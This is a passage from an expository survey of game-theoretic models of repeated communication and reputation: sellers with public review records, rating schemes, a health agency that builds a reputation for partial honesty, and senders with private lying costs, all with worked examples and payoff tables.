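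Public feedback can also lead an expert to overtreat. *Credence Goods, Consumer Feedback and (in)Efficiency*, by Ayouni and Lanzi, studies an expert whose diagnosis sometimes fails and whose customers report both the treatment and its result. When he can't tell what is wrong, he gives the major treatment even if a major problem is unlikely, which he would not do without the feedback. This is probably because a failed minor treatment looks bad in the record, while an unnecessary major one may look like a success.

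The mechanic would do honest work if nobody kept a record of it, so the threat of losing customers can only make his work less honest. The same threat can give the online seller a reason to tell the truth.

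## The seller with a public record: credibility from the threat of being ignored

Motorists avoid the mechanic because they suspect that he might be a bad one. If buyers are sure that the online seller wants to sell every item, good or bad, nothing in his record can change their view of his motives. But they can stop listening to him if his record contains a lie. Best and Quigley ask how much credibility this threat can produce by itself.

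### How patient an honest seller must be

Suppose each buyer sees all the seller's past recommendations and the true quality of every past item. Buyers follow his advice until he recommends a bad item, and from then on they ignore him.

He is tempted to lie only when he has a bad item. A lie earns him 1 today and nothing afterwards. Honesty earns him nothing today, but from the next period on he makes an average of 1/3 per period. He is therefore willing to be honest if

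δ / (3(1 − δ)) ≥ 1,

which means that δ must be at least 3/4. Best and Quigley derive this condition in an early draft, where the seller is a construction firm that wants a mayor to approve its projects. If only one item in ten were good, the seller would need a discount factor of about 0.91, because an honest seller would have fewer sales to look forward to.

Buyers can deter the seller from lying by ignoring him for a limited time. If δ is 0.9, he loses more from a lie than he gains, even if only the next four buyers ignore him and later ones trust him again. Any punishment long enough to deter lying gives him the same payoff, because he never lies and so is never punished.

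This credibility is less secure than the kind that comes from buyers' doubt about the seller's type. It would unravel, as in the chain-store paradox, if the series of buyers had a known end. There is also an equilibrium in which buyers ignore him from the start. A patient seller who can imitate an always-honest type earns about 1/3 in every equilibrium, but here 1/3 is only the most he can earn.

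### Why more patience does not earn him more

With a binding rule, the seller would recommend half his bad items and earn 2/3. To do the same without one, he must say "buy" for half his bad items and "don't buy" for the rest, which he will do only if both are equally good for him. Saying "buy" earns him 1 today, so it must also reduce his later sales by exactly 1.

If he is very patient, this means three buyers must ignore him after each lie, since a buyer who listens is worth 1/3 to him on average. He lies to one listening buyer in three. Of every six buyers, three ignore him and three listen, and two of those who listen buy. He therefore earns 1/3 per period, the same as he would by being honest. An honest seller's buyers would also gain 1/3 each on average, while these buyers gain nothing.

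Economists call this on-path punishment, a loss of trust that occurs even though everyone behaves as expected. Buyers know the seller will lie about half his bad items, but they still have to punish him each time, because otherwise he would lie about all of them.

Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, gives a short proof that no other pattern of lies and punishments does better. Whenever, in equilibrium, some message would produce a sale, there must be another that would not, because, as in a single meeting, not every message can persuade buyers. The seller must sometimes send this other message when he has a bad item. Suppose he sends it every time he has one. He loses nothing, because he was already willing to send it. But he now sells only good items and earns at most 1/3, so his equilibrium payoff is also at most 1/3. Pei adds that the same limit applies to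 a patient seller if buyers think he might be an always-honest type, or any other type that follows a fixed rule without randomizing.

*Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) had already shown the general problem. When a long-run player has to randomize to influence short-run opponents, she must do worse later after outcomes that favor her and better after outcomes that don't, which lowers the most she can earn. When all the players stay, they can influence one another through threats about the future, so she doesn't need to randomize in this way. Those threats have no effect on a buyer who comes only once.

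Oddly, the loss in their result remains however close δ is to 1, but disappears if the player weights all periods equally and cares only about her long-run average payoff. Opponents can then track her payoffs over time, punishing her when she is ahead of a target and rewarding her when she falls behind. Corrections that take a finite number of periods don't change her long-run average, but they always reduce the payoff of a player who discounts the future.

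### Commitment, repetition and a single meeting

Best and Quigley put the three situations into comparable formulas. For any rule from states to messages, a patient sender's average payoff is as follows:

- With commitment, take the average payoff from the messages he sends in each state, and weight the states by their probabilities.
- With repeated play and a full, accurate record, take the lowest payoff from any message he sends in each state, and weight the states in the same way.
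- In a single meeting, take the lowest payoff from any message he sends in any state.

In each situation, the most he can earn is the highest figure any rule gives. For a single meeting, a rule is an equilibrium only if he earns the same from every message, but this doesn't change the maximum. The table applies the formulas to the seller.

| Rule | Commitment | Repeated play with a full record | Single meeting |
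|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend good items only | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Recommend good items and half the bad ones | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The middle formula uses the lowest payoff because punishment cancels the extra gain from any better-paying message in the same state. If the sender uses only one message in each state, there is no extra gain to cancel. Best and Quigley prove that, outside knife-edge cases, a patient sender with a full and accurate record can earn his commitment payoff if and only if his best rule never randomizes.

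This is discouraging because Kamenica and Lin show that, with finitely many states and actions, commitment is valuable only if the best rule randomizes. In such settings, a full record falls short of commitment whenever commitment would have helped. But repetition can fully replace commitment when the receiver's action varies continuously. Best and Quigley mention a model of a central bank whose announcements influence what households and firms expect. The bank's best rule conceals some information but doesn't randomize, so the bank could sustain it by repetition if the public later learned what the bank had known.

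A full record can also make the seller more honest than he would choose to be under a binding rule. Suppose buyers differ slightly in how sure they need to be before they buy, so a more credible recommendation sells more often. If the seller could commit to a rule, he would recommend some bad items and accept somewhat fewer sales per recommendation. Without commitment, he keeps only what he earns on good items, so he does best by telling the truth, which makes "buy" as convincing as possible.

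### When reviews are sometimes wrong

So far buyers have learned the exact quality of past items. Best and Quigley also consider reviews that are right with probability p > 1/2. If p is below 1, a bad review after a recommendation may mean that the seller lied or that the reviewer was wrong about a good item.

To keep the seller honest, buyers must punish him after every such review. If he recommends a bad item, he gets a bad review with probability p, so the punishment must cost him 1/p to cancel the gain of 1 from the sale. But an honest seller also gets a bad review for a fraction 1 − p of his good items. Each good item therefore earns him 1 from the sale and costs him (1 − p)/p in expected punishment. One item in three is good, so his average payoff is

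(1/3) × (1 − (1 − p)/p) = (2p − 1)/(3p).

If p is 0.9, this is 0.8/2.7, or about 0.296. The seller never lies, yet about one buyer in nine ignores him because of a mistaken review. Honesty also requires more patience because he has less to lose, so the minimum δ rises from 0.75 to 0.79.

Buyers who see the full record can't avoid this loss by waiting for many reviews and punishing only a suspicious average. After a run of good reviews, the seller could lie without making his average suspicious, and the next buyer, knowing this, would ignore him. She trusts him only if a bad review of her own item would reduce his future profits enough to deter a lie, regardless of the earlier reviews. Fudenberg and Levine (1994), in *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players*, find that such losses are common. A long-run player who faces short-run opponents can generally earn more if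 they see exactly what it did.

### A coin under a cup

Best and Quigley's first remedy deals with the randomization. The seller shakes a coin in a cup, puts the cup upside down on the table and peeks at the coin. The buyer watches but cannot see the coin. The seller then inspects the item, learns its quality and gives his advice, and the buyer decides. Afterwards she lifts the cup and records the coin along with her review.

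The seller says "don't buy" only if the item is bad and the coin shows tails. A buyer who hears "buy" does not know how the coin landed, so she thinks the item is good with probability 1/2 and buys it. Later buyers can check whether he followed the rule, since selling a bad item is a violation only if the coin showed tails. If reviews are always right, he never has to be punished and earns the full 2/3. He also needs less patience than an honest seller, a δ of only 0.6, because he has more to lose.

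The coin must stay hidden until the buyer has decided. If she saw heads, she would know that the seller was about to recommend the item whatever its quality, and she would ignore him. The result must become public afterwards, and the seller must have no control over it. Best and Quigley suggest that cryptography could replace the coin online, by locking in a random number that nobody else can read until a set time.

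If reviews are sometimes wrong, the coin still helps, because buyers need to punish a bad review only when the coin showed tails. When p is 0.9, the seller earns about 0.648. Mistaken reviews still reduce what he earns, and the coin doesn't help a seller who wants to be completely honest.

A group of receivers can sometimes replace the coin. In another of Best and Quigley's examples, a boss knows whether a project is good, and each worker will work only if the project is at least 50% likely to be good. The boss privately tells everyone to work if the project is good, and tells a randomly chosen half to work if it is bad. A worker who is told to work cannot tell whether everyone else was too, but the project's output later shows whether the boss kept to the rule. The persuasion benefits everyone because the workers share the output and each would otherwise do too little.

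### A rating that hides the record

The second remedy deals with mistaken reviews as well. A website collects the reviews but shows buyers only a rating, which is either good or bad:

1. The seller starts with a good rating, which lasts for a fixed number of reviews, say 1,000.
2. Each buyer sees the rating and hears his advice about her item. She does not see past reviews or know how many remain before the next test.
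3. After the last review, the website counts the bad ones. If there are few enough, he keeps his good rating for another 1,000.
4. If there are too many, his rating is bad for a fixed number of periods, during which buyers ignore him. He then gets a good rating again.

Suppose reviews are right 90% of the time. An honest seller would get bad reviews on 10% of the items he recommended, compared with 50% if he recommended half his bad items and 63% if he recommended all of them. Over 1,000 reviews, chance would rarely move the number of bad reviews by more than 50. If the limit is 500 bad reviews, a seller who aims for 450 will almost always pass, and he loses almost nothing to mistaken reviews. With a longer phase he can aim closer to the limit, and his payoff approaches 2/3. He has to be very patient, because the penalty for a lie may come much later.

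The seller prefers earlier sales to later ones, so he lies more at the start of a phase. A buyer who knew that a phase had just begun would ignore him, and the scheme would fail. If buyers don't know where they are in the phase, they can judge him only by his average behavior, and on average his advice is good enough to follow.

A coarser record, such as the rating, can support more persuasion because the seller has to be credible only on average. With a full record, he has to be credible to every buyer given everything that has happened so far, which requires a punishment after every bad review. The next table compares his average payoffs if he is very patient.

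| Accuracy of reviews | Full record | Full record and coin | Well-designed rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.333 | 0.667 | close to 0.667 |
| 90% | 0.296 | 0.648 | close to 0.667 |
| 75% | 0.222 | 0.611 | close to 0.667 |
| 60% | 0.111 | 0.556 | close to 0.667 |

Best and Quigley prove in the 2024 published version that coarse summary statistics can support, without loss, any communication equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk, including the one that matches his best binding rule.

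The test has to use reviews, because if the website only limited how many items the seller could recommend, he would use up his allowance on the first buyers, whatever the quality of their items. The rule that has required US brokerages to publish the overall mix of their recommendations since 2002 may have the same weakness.

### Who gains, and who checks the website

The website's limit on bad reviews determines how the seller and buyers share the gains. In the example, a limit just above 10% makes the seller almost completely honest, and he and the buyers each gain about 1/3, while a limit near 50% gives him nearly all the gains.

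Whether buyers do better with a rating than with a full record depends on how accurate the reviews are. If reviews are right 90% of the time, each buyer gets 0.296 on average from an honest seller with a full record. A rating improves on that only if it makes the seller recommend fewer than one in 18 of his bad items. If reviews are right only 60% of the time, a full record gives each buyer 0.111 on average, and a rating is better as long as the seller recommends fewer than a third of his bad items.

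Best and Quigley suppose that the website takes a share of sellers' profits. It still has some reason to protect buyers, because sellers will not come if buyers stay away. The website sets a stricter limit if buyers respond strongly to how well they do there, and a looser one if sellers are the ones who might leave. By similar reasoning, if social media companies rated news sources for accuracy, unknown sources and their readers would gain, because nobody tracks these sources now, but readers of well-known outlets could lose.

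Pei objects that although the seller no longer has to commit, this solution relies on a third party, the website, that can commit to the record system. A website that earns a share of the seller's profits loses money whenever it gives him a bad rating, so it has a reason to report that he passed a test he failed.

Best and Quigley reply that the website needs less commitment power than the seller would. It has no private information about the items and promises only to summarize reviews by a fixed rule. It could also publish the full record at the end of each good phase, so that anyone could check the rating. The reply is fairly strong because the rule assigns one rating to each set of reviews, so users could detect any departure from it in the published record. The threat of losing users could then enforce the rule without any punishment in equilibrium. The website would have to delay publication,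 however, because a buyer who saw last month's record appear this morning would know that a new phase had just begun. The published reviews would also have to be genuine.

### When the receiver stays too

If the receiver also stays for the long run, the two sides can do more for each other and can also renegotiate. In *Relational communication*, Kolotilin and Li (2021) study a sender and a receiver who meet repeatedly and can make voluntary payments. In one example, an advocate of looser gun laws advises a politician who wants to follow public opinion. The politician never learns directly whether the advice was true.

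Payments can make the advice credible immediately. The advocate attaches a larger contribution to a stronger claim about public support, and sets the amounts so that each claim is worth its contribution only when it is true. Because the money goes to the politician, it is not wasted, and the two can share the benefits of honest advice. Full disclosure is then always possible, even if neither side is patient.

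The remaining difficulty is that the politician, after hearing the advice, may choose the most popular policy and ignore the advocate's wishes. Only the value of the relationship prevents this, and that value may be too small when the two disagree strongly. The advocate may then do better to be vague about how unpopular looser laws are, because precise information would make the politician more tempted to defect. In this model, vague advice need not mean that the advocate lacks credibility. Kolotilin and Li find that more patient partners share more information.

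The threat of ignoring a liar is also less believable when the same receiver keeps returning. A buyer who comes once cannot negotiate on behalf of later buyers. After a lie, though, a regular customer can forgive the seller because both would gain by starting again. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) therefore rules out any plan in which both sides would prefer to switch from one part of it to another, and proves that no remaining plan gives the receiver close to her best payoff.

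The seller example shows how much this can cost her. Suppose both sides are very patient and the same buyer comes every period. He tells the truth, and in return she buys every good item and a share b of the items he admits are bad. If he lies, she punishes him for a while by buying only a share g of the items he calls good. The punishment must satisfy two conditions:

- He must not gain by lying all the time and selling a share g of everything, so g must be less than 1/3 + 2b/3, his payoff from honesty.
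- She must do at least as well during the punishment as before it, or she would agree to end it. So g/3 must be at least 1/3 − 2b/3.

Both can hold only if b is above 1/4, which means she has to buy more than a quarter of the items he tells her are bad. Her average payoff is then below 1/6, less than half of what honest advice could have given her. Kivinen and Kuzmics describe another way to reach a similar compromise, in which the adviser exaggerates and the receiver knows this but acts as if she believed him.

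## The health agency: a reputation for being truthful most of the time

When buyers see a full and accurate record of the online seller's past advice, he can earn no more than an honest seller does. Best and Quigley got around this limit by changing what buyers observe. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) keeps the full record but adds uncertainty about the sender's type.

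One of their examples is a health agency that monitors an infectious disease. In each period the risk is either high or low, and the agency issues a warning or an all-clear. People then take precautions only if they think the risk is at least as likely to be high as low. The agency gets a payoff of 1 whenever they take precautions, whatever the risk. Afterwards everyone learns what the risk was. Members of the public are short-run receivers because no one anonymous person can influence what the agency does later.

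People think the agency may be a commitment type that always warns them when the risk is high and also in a fixed share of low-risk periods. This share is small enough that people would follow the agency's warnings even if they knew it was this type. A strategic agency can therefore try to build a reputation for exaggerating, but not too often. Mathevet and colleagues suggest that the International Monetary Fund or the US Federal Reserve might do something similar. They quote Alan Greenspan, who told Congress in 1987 that as a central banker he had "learned to mumble with great incoherence."

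In the case used below, the risk is high in a quarter of all periods, the commitment type issues a false warning in 20% of low-risk periods, and δ is 0.98.

### Why a small doubt seems to do too much

An agency that always tells the truth earns 0.25 per period. If it could commit to a rule, it would earn 0.50 by also issuing false warnings in one-third of low-risk periods, the highest rate at which people would still follow its warnings.

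If people are sure the agency is strategic, it can earn at most 0.25 without commitment, however patient it is. But if they give a small probability to a commitment type that lies in slightly less than a third of low-risk periods, Fudenberg and Levine's general bound guarantees a patient enough agency almost 0.50 in every equilibrium. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) notes that, in a wide class of games, a commitment type that randomizes can lift a patient player above the best payoff available without commitment types.

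Mathevet and colleagues call this "almost troubling", because the doubt doesn't change what people can observe. The agency will still mix truth and lies in low-risk periods only if lying hurts it later, and without types that later loss limits its payoff to 0.25.

A short calculation shows why. Let V be the agency's best average payoff, and let W be its average payoff after an honest all-clear. The agency is always willing to tell the truth, so V can be calculated as if it always did:

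V = 0.25 + 0.75 × [δ / (1 − δ)] × (W − V).

The first term is the payoff from truthful warnings, and the second is the reward for honest all-clears. Without types, the same game starts again every period, so W cannot be higher than V, which is already the best payoff available. Honesty therefore earns no reward, and V is at most 0.25. People can deter lies only with punishments that also deprive them of useful warnings.

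Once people have doubts about the agency's type, what happens in the next period depends on its reputation. An honest all-clear improves that reputation, and the best payoff at the new reputation can be higher than V. Mathevet and colleagues compare reputation to an inventory that the agency builds up by telling the truth and runs down by lying. Lying benefits the agency today but lowers its future payoffs, so people don't have to ignore useful advice to punish it.

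### How the agency earns trust

Let p be the agency's reputation for being the commitment type. Let c be the share of low-risk periods in which the commitment type lies, and y the share in which a strategic agency lies. Both types always warn people when the risk is high, so a correct warning leaves p unchanged. In a low-risk period, Bayes' rule gives a new reputation of

- p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − y)] after an honest all-clear
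- pc / [pc + (1 − p)y] after a false warning.

If p is 0.5, c is 20% and y is 35%, an honest all-clear raises the agency's reputation to about 0.55, and a lie lowers it to about 0.36.

Whatever its reputation, a strategic agency lies more often in equilibrium than the commitment type does. If it didn't, an all-clear would not improve its reputation, and it would gain nothing by giving one.

Write V(p) for the agency's best average payoff at reputation p, and p⁺ and p⁻ for its reputation after an honest all-clear and after a lie. A lie earns it 1 today, which adds 1 − δ to its average payoff. If people follow its warnings and a lie costs it only reputation, it is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when

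δ × [V(p⁺) − V(p⁻)] = 1 − δ.

With a δ of 0.98, the gap between V(p⁺) and V(p⁻) must be 0.0204. This gap is the gain from honesty plus the loss from lying. The earlier formula implies that V(p) equals 0.25 plus 0.75 times the gain's share of the gap. The agency is therefore back at 0.25 if the whole gap is a loss, and it earns the full 0.50 if a third of the gap is a gain.

The agency's lying rate adjusts until the gap between its reputation after an all-clear and after a lie is just large enough to deter it from lying more often. In the example, if people expected it to lie only 25% of the time, its reputation would move to 0.52 after an all-clear and 0.44 after a lie. If that gap were too small to deter it, the agency would lie more often. Once people came to expect this, they would learn more about its type from each report, and lying would hurt its reputation more.

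### Low, middling and very high reputations

Mathevet and colleagues computed the full set of equilibrium payoffs for many combinations of risk, patience and commitment type. They focus on the equilibrium that is best for the agency. In this equilibrium, the agency's behavior depends on which of three ranges its reputation is in.

When its reputation is low, the agency lies just often enough that people are indifferent about following its warnings. In the computed case, a lie then multiplies its reputation by 0.6 and an honest all-clear by 1.2, so a reputation of 1% becomes 0.6% or 1.2%. The agency's payoffs at these two reputations differ too little to deter a lie. People therefore have to add a punishment, for example by using a public lottery to decide whether to switch to an equilibrium that is worse for the agency. This wastes useful advice, as punishments do in the model without types.

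An impatient agency may need even stronger deterrence. People may then have to ignore some warnings before knowing whether they are true, which punishes the agency for honest warnings as well as false ones. In the computations, this never happens when δ is at least 0.91.

The middle range begins where the agency's best payoff reaches about 0.45. From there on, the change in reputation is enough to deter lies without further punishment. The agency still lies sometimes, but people strictly prefer to follow its warnings.

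At very high reputations, a strategic agency issues a warning in every period. People still follow its warnings because they are nearly certain that it is the commitment type. They would not if its reputation were below 5/6, because false warnings would then be too common overall. A single all-clear would give the agency a perfect reputation, and people would follow every later warning. But its average payoff is already at least 0.98 in this range, so the improvement is too small to justify giving up one warning.

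A strategic agency that starts with a middling reputation will rarely get this far. With a δ of 0.98, the gap between its payoff and 0.25 grows by only 2.7% with each honest all-clear. Moving from the bottom of the middle range to the top range would take roughly 50 all-clears without a lie, and the agency is tempted to lie each time.

Mathevet and colleagues mention Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal evidence that firms exploit a very good reputation. Volkswagen fits the model loosely at best, because it hid its cheating for years, whereas everyone in the model discovers each lie by the end of the period.

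The agency's behavior can depend on more than its current reputation, because people may be punishing it for a recent lie. So, unlike with the market commentator, there is usually no equilibrium in which reputation alone determines what happens.

Some of this account rests on computation rather than proof. The later proofs assume that the agency's best payoff always rises with its reputation. This could fail because a better reputation usually raises the agency's worst payoff too, which weakens the available punishments and could leave people less able to trust it. Mathevet and colleagues adopt the assumption because they found no case in which this problem outweighed the benefit. They also rely on computation for the finding that each range is a single unbroken interval when δ is at least 0.91. With less patience, an agency whose reputation improves can pass from the low range into the middle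 one and back again.

### What a very patient agency does

As δ approaches 1, the middle range expands to cover almost all reputations. Throughout that range, a strategic agency's lying rate approaches one-third, the rate under its best binding rule. Therefore, for any fixed number of early periods, a patient enough agency and its public behave almost exactly as they would in Bayesian persuasion.

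This is true even if the commitment type lies much less than a third of the time, so people don't have to suspect that the agency follows the ideal rule. That partly answers the objection that nobody would believe in such a type, since an agency that sometimes exaggerates is easier to imagine than one that lies at exactly the most profitable rate.

The agency's payoff, however, stays below 0.50. Mathevet and colleagues calculate it with a method they call stationary promise-keeping. The agency is indifferent between lying and telling the truth in every low-risk period, so it would earn the same payoff by keeping its reputation near some chosen level, lying when its reputation is at or above that level and telling the truth when its reputation is below it.

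In the example, a lie multiplies the odds that the agency is the commitment type by 0.6, and an all-clear multiplies them by 1.2. It takes about 2.8 all-clears to make up for one lie. The agency can therefore lie in 1 / 3.8, or 26%, of low-risk periods without losing its reputation, which gives it an average payoff of

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.263) = 0.447.

The table applies the same method to other commitment types. Its last column assumes that a strategic agency lies in a third of low-risk periods.

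| How often the commitment type lies when risk is low | Payoff from following its rule and being believed | Very patient agency's best payoff | Average time for the odds to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.400 | 5 periods |
| 20% | 0.400 | 0.447 | 19 periods |
| 30% | 0.475 | 0.487 | about 360 periods |

The agency earns more than it would by imitating the commitment type exactly, because it also gains from lying more often than that type does, which uses up its reputation. It earns about 0.50 per period while people trust it, but its overall payoff is below 0.50 because its reputation tends to fall, and once it has lost that reputation it earns at most 0.25. If the commitment type lies almost as often as the strategic agency, people take much longer to tell them apart, so the agency loses its reputation later and the loss matters less.

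If the commitment type hardly ever lies, the best payoff falls back toward 0.25. This agrees with Pei's finding that a type that never randomizes cannot raise a patient sender's payoff above the truth-telling payoff. These figures are for the agency's best equilibrium, whereas the general bound with the 20% type guarantees a patient enough agency only about 0.40 in every equilibrium.

The lying rate settles at one-third because reputation hardly affects the payoff of a very patient agency. It takes at most 25 honest all-clears to raise its reputation from 10% to 90%, and each adds less than (1 − δ)/δ to its average payoff. When δ is 0.999, its average payoffs at those two reputations therefore differ by at most about 0.025.

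Suppose that at some reputation the agency lied noticeably more than a third of the time. Holding its reputation at that level would earn it more than 0.447, unless its lying rate rose steeply with reputation. But then it would lie even more at a slightly better reputation, where the same argument applies. Eventually, one all-clear would restore so much trust that the agency could lie many times before it needed another. Its payoff would then be much higher than at low reputations, which contradicts the finding that the two payoffs are nearly equal.

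The convergence proof also assumes that a patient agency's lying rate rises with its reputation. Mathevet and colleagues expected to prove this but could not, so the result is conditional on it. The assumption holds in nearly all the cases they computed, though it sometimes fails at low or moderate patience. At high patience it fails for only one combination, in which the risk is high 45% of the time and the commitment type lies 18% of the time. They suspect a numerical error there because the payoff curve is extremely steep.

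### When the type to imitate is too good

If an agency with unlimited patience could choose which commitment type to imitate, it would do best to choose one that lies just under a third of the time. But for any fixed discount factor, however high, a type whose lying rate is too close to a third is almost worthless unless the agency's reputation is already close to perfect.

Suppose the commitment type lies in 33% of low-risk periods and the agency's reputation is 50%. A strategic agency can lie in only about 33.7% of low-risk periods before people stop following its warnings. At that rate, the two types are almost impossible to tell apart, so an honest all-clear raises the agency's reputation from 50% to only 50.25%.

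To raise its reputation from 50% to 99%, the agency would have to give at least 137 all-clears in a row. With a δ of 0.98, the amount by which its payoff exceeds 0.25 must grow by at least 2.7% with each all-clear, or about 40-fold in total. No payoff can be higher than 1, so that amount can be at most 0.75 at the end and about 0.02 at the start. The agency therefore earns no more than about 0.27 with a reputation of 50%, barely more than it would earn with no reputation. If it were patient enough, it would earn nearly 0.50 with the same type.

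Mathevet and colleagues find the same pattern in less extreme cases. When δ is 0.9 or 0.95, an agency does better with a type that lies 20% of the time than with one that lies 30% of the time, at every reputation up to 85%. The ranking reverses as δ approaches 1.

In another version of the model, the agency begins by announcing which of several commitment types it is. A strategic agency must announce each type some of the time. If it never announced one, people would fully believe any agency that did, and the strategic agency would then want to announce it too. It announces the more useful types more often, which makes people more skeptical of those announcements, so in equilibrium every announcement is equally good for it. A moderately patient agency may therefore announce a type more honest than the ideal more often than it announces one close to the ideal.

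### How the reputation runs out

The agency's reputation disappears in the long run, as Cripps and colleagues showed for reputations under noisy monitoring. Their theorem applies even though people here see every state and every message exactly, because, as they point out, a commitment type that randomizes makes monitoring imperfect in effect. Here, a false warning is only a noisy sign of which type issued it.

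The agency's reputation could settle above zero only if people came to expect both types to lie equally often. A lie would then hardly affect its reputation, so a strategic agency would lie every time, and people would start learning its type again.

This does not contradict Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee. They start with a given reputation and then consider an agency patient enough to benefit from it. Cripps and colleagues start with a given discount factor and let time pass until the reputation is too small to be much use to an agency that patient. In the example, if a strategic agency starts with a reputation of 50% and lies a third of the time, its reputation will typically fall to 2% or 3% after 100 periods. But with a δ of 0.98, those 100 periods carry 87% of the weight in its average payoff.

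More patience does not remove this loss if the commitment type stays the same. A more patient agency can keep behaving as if it had committed to the ideal rule until its reputation is much lower, but it also cares more about what happens after that. These two effects balance, so its best payoff with the 20% type approaches 0.447 rather than 0.50.

The public benefits only modestly from the agency in the early periods. People would make the right choice 75% of the time if they ignored the agency, and always if they followed an honest one. If the agency has a reputation of 50% and lies a third of the time when it is strategic, people who follow its warnings are right 80% of the time. This five-point advantage over ignoring the agency shrinks as its reputation falls.

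Cripps and colleagues show that play eventually approaches an equilibrium of the game without types. The agency's public could then get full honesty, babbling or something in between. The agency may hardly care which, because this happens so far in the future, but the people alive then will. An outside observer who doesn't know how long an agency has been issuing warnings may also learn more from the long run than from the start.

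A reputation can last if a new type occasionally replaces the old one, as might happen when an agency gets a new director. In *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson study replacements that the short-run players don't notice. They find lower bounds on the long-run player's payoff, both at the start and after any history that can occur in equilibrium. If the short-run players consider enough types possible, both bounds approach the commitment payoff as the long-run player becomes more patient and replacements become rarer, provided the two change at suitable rates. This happens, for example, when the players interact very frequently.

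## Senders who dislike lying to an unknown degree

The health agency can earn more than an honest one because people think it might follow a fixed rule regardless of its interest. In *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost*, Pei (2020) questions whether anyone with reasonable goals would follow such a rule in every period. In the published version of the model, Pei therefore lets every type choose freely. Every type would gain by deceiving a buyer who trusted it, and the types differ only in how much they dislike lying.

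### The cost of a lie

The model applies to the online seller with one good item in three. He earns 1 from a sale and loses c whenever his recommendation is false. The value of c never changes, and only he knows it. Buyers see the quality of every past item and what he said about it. For now, every value of c that buyers think possible is below 1, so any seller would rather lie to sell a bad item than admit it is bad.

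The table shows what he earns per period on average.

| | Buyers follow his advice | Buyers ignore him |
|---|---|---|
| He recommends only good items | 1/3 | 0 |
| He recommends everything | 1 − 2c/3 | −2c/3 |

The seller dislikes making a false recommendation even if nobody believes it. In the 2020 draft, Pei links this view of lying to Kant and shows that the main conclusions also hold if the seller dislikes lying only when the lie harms a buyer.

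With a binding rule, the seller would still recommend half his bad items and earn 2/3 − c/3. Without one, if buyers know how much he dislikes lying, he can earn at most 1/3, however patient he is. The reason is the same as for a seller who doesn't mind lying.

### What changes when buyers are unsure

Now suppose buyers think the seller's cost of lying might be 1/2 or 0. Call him reluctant if it is 1/2 and shameless if it is 0.

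Let C be the highest cost that buyers think possible, and let p be the share of good items. Pei proves that the highest payoff a very patient seller with cost c can approach in equilibrium is

p × [1 + (C − c) / (2p + C(1 − 2p))].

When p is 1/3, this is 1/3 + (C − c)/(2 + C). The reluctant seller can therefore earn 1/3, as he could if buyers knew his cost. The shameless seller can earn 8/15, or about 0.53, but would earn only 1/3 if buyers knew he was shameless.

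Two limits produce the formula. First, buyers with a full record eventually predict the seller's behavior well, so in the periods when they trust him, he can recommend at most half his bad items on average. Second, the reluctant seller could copy the shameless one, so the shameless seller's behavior must be worth at most 1/3 to someone with a cost of 1/2.

If buyers always trusted the shameless seller and he recommended half his bad items, a reluctant seller who copied him would earn 1/2. That is too much, so buyers must sometimes ignore the shameless seller. In the best arrangement for him, they do so a fifth of the time, and he recommends everything while they do. The two sellers would then earn the following from this behavior:

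- reluctant: (0.8 × 1/2) − (0.2 × 1/3) = 1/3
- shameless: 0.8 × 2/3 = 8/15.

Being ignored costs both of them sales, but only the reluctant seller also suffers from telling lies that nobody believes. The punishment therefore makes copying unattractive at a fairly low cost to the shameless seller. (In Pei's construction, even a reluctant seller recommends everything while buyers ignore him, because telling the truth then would lower his later payoffs.)

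The reluctant seller gains nothing from buyers' uncertainty because he has nobody more trustworthy to imitate. Suppose he were certain to lie about a bad item to a buyer who would believe him. She would believe him only if a shameless seller might have admitted that the item was bad. That admission would prove the seller shameless, and he could earn at most 1/3 from then on. If a shameless seller is willing to make it anyway, lying can't be worth more than 1/3 to him, and it is worth no more to a reluctant seller, who dislikes lying more.

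With many possible costs, each type's best payoff still depends only on its own cost and the highest one. A seller gains most from imitating the type with the highest cost, because its reputation is worth the most. Buyers would be easier to convince if he imitated a more common type, but a very patient seller hardly minds how long it takes to convince them. The limit would be the same even if only one seller in a thousand had the highest cost, though he might need more patience to approach it. *Trust and Betrayals* has a parallel result for a seller whose gain from betraying buyers is private, in which only his own gain and the smallest gain that buyers think possible matter.

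### How a seller can keep revealing himself

The shameless seller can average more than 1/3 only by behaving differently from the reluctant one, which gives buyers evidence about his type. The more patient he is, the more periods he must do this in to raise his average payoff, so it seems that buyers would soon learn that he is shameless.

In Pei's solution, buyers learn very slowly. Suppose they initially think a seller is equally likely to be reluctant to lie or shameless. In one version of the construction, a reluctant seller lies about 49.5% of his bad items and a shameless one about 50.5%. If a seller admits that an item is bad, buyers raise their estimate of the chance that he is reluctant from 50% to 50.5%. If he lies, they lower it to 49.5%. One lie reveals little because both kinds of seller lie almost equally often, and a shameless seller can restore his reputation by being honest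 about the next bad item.

A shameless seller rebuilds his reputation so that he can later earn more than an honest seller could. Once buyers are nearly certain that he is reluctant to lie, he lies about every bad item. They still follow his advice because a reluctant seller would admit to enough of the bad ones. If buyers knew his cost of lying, they could not trust him when he was certain to lie, because they would know that he was not a more honest type.

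The learning phase ends when an admission convinces buyers that the seller is reluctant to lie, or when he has lied so often that his promised payoff allows no more lies. After that, both kinds of seller alternate between being honest, when buyers trust them, and recommending everything, when buyers ignore them. Buyers may never find out which kind they are dealing with. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Cripps and colleagues, which applies only when every signal can occur whatever the long-run player does.

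The later buyers whom the seller can persuade therefore get honest advice. Buyers in the learning phase follow advice that leaves them no better off on average than if they had stayed away.

### Approaching the commitment payoff

If buyers think a higher cost is possible, the shameless seller does better.

| Highest cost buyers think possible | Share of time they ignore a shameless seller | His highest payoff |
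|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33% | 0.444 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.533 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 0.606 |
| 0.9 | 3% | 0.644 |
| 0.99 | 0.3% | 0.664 |

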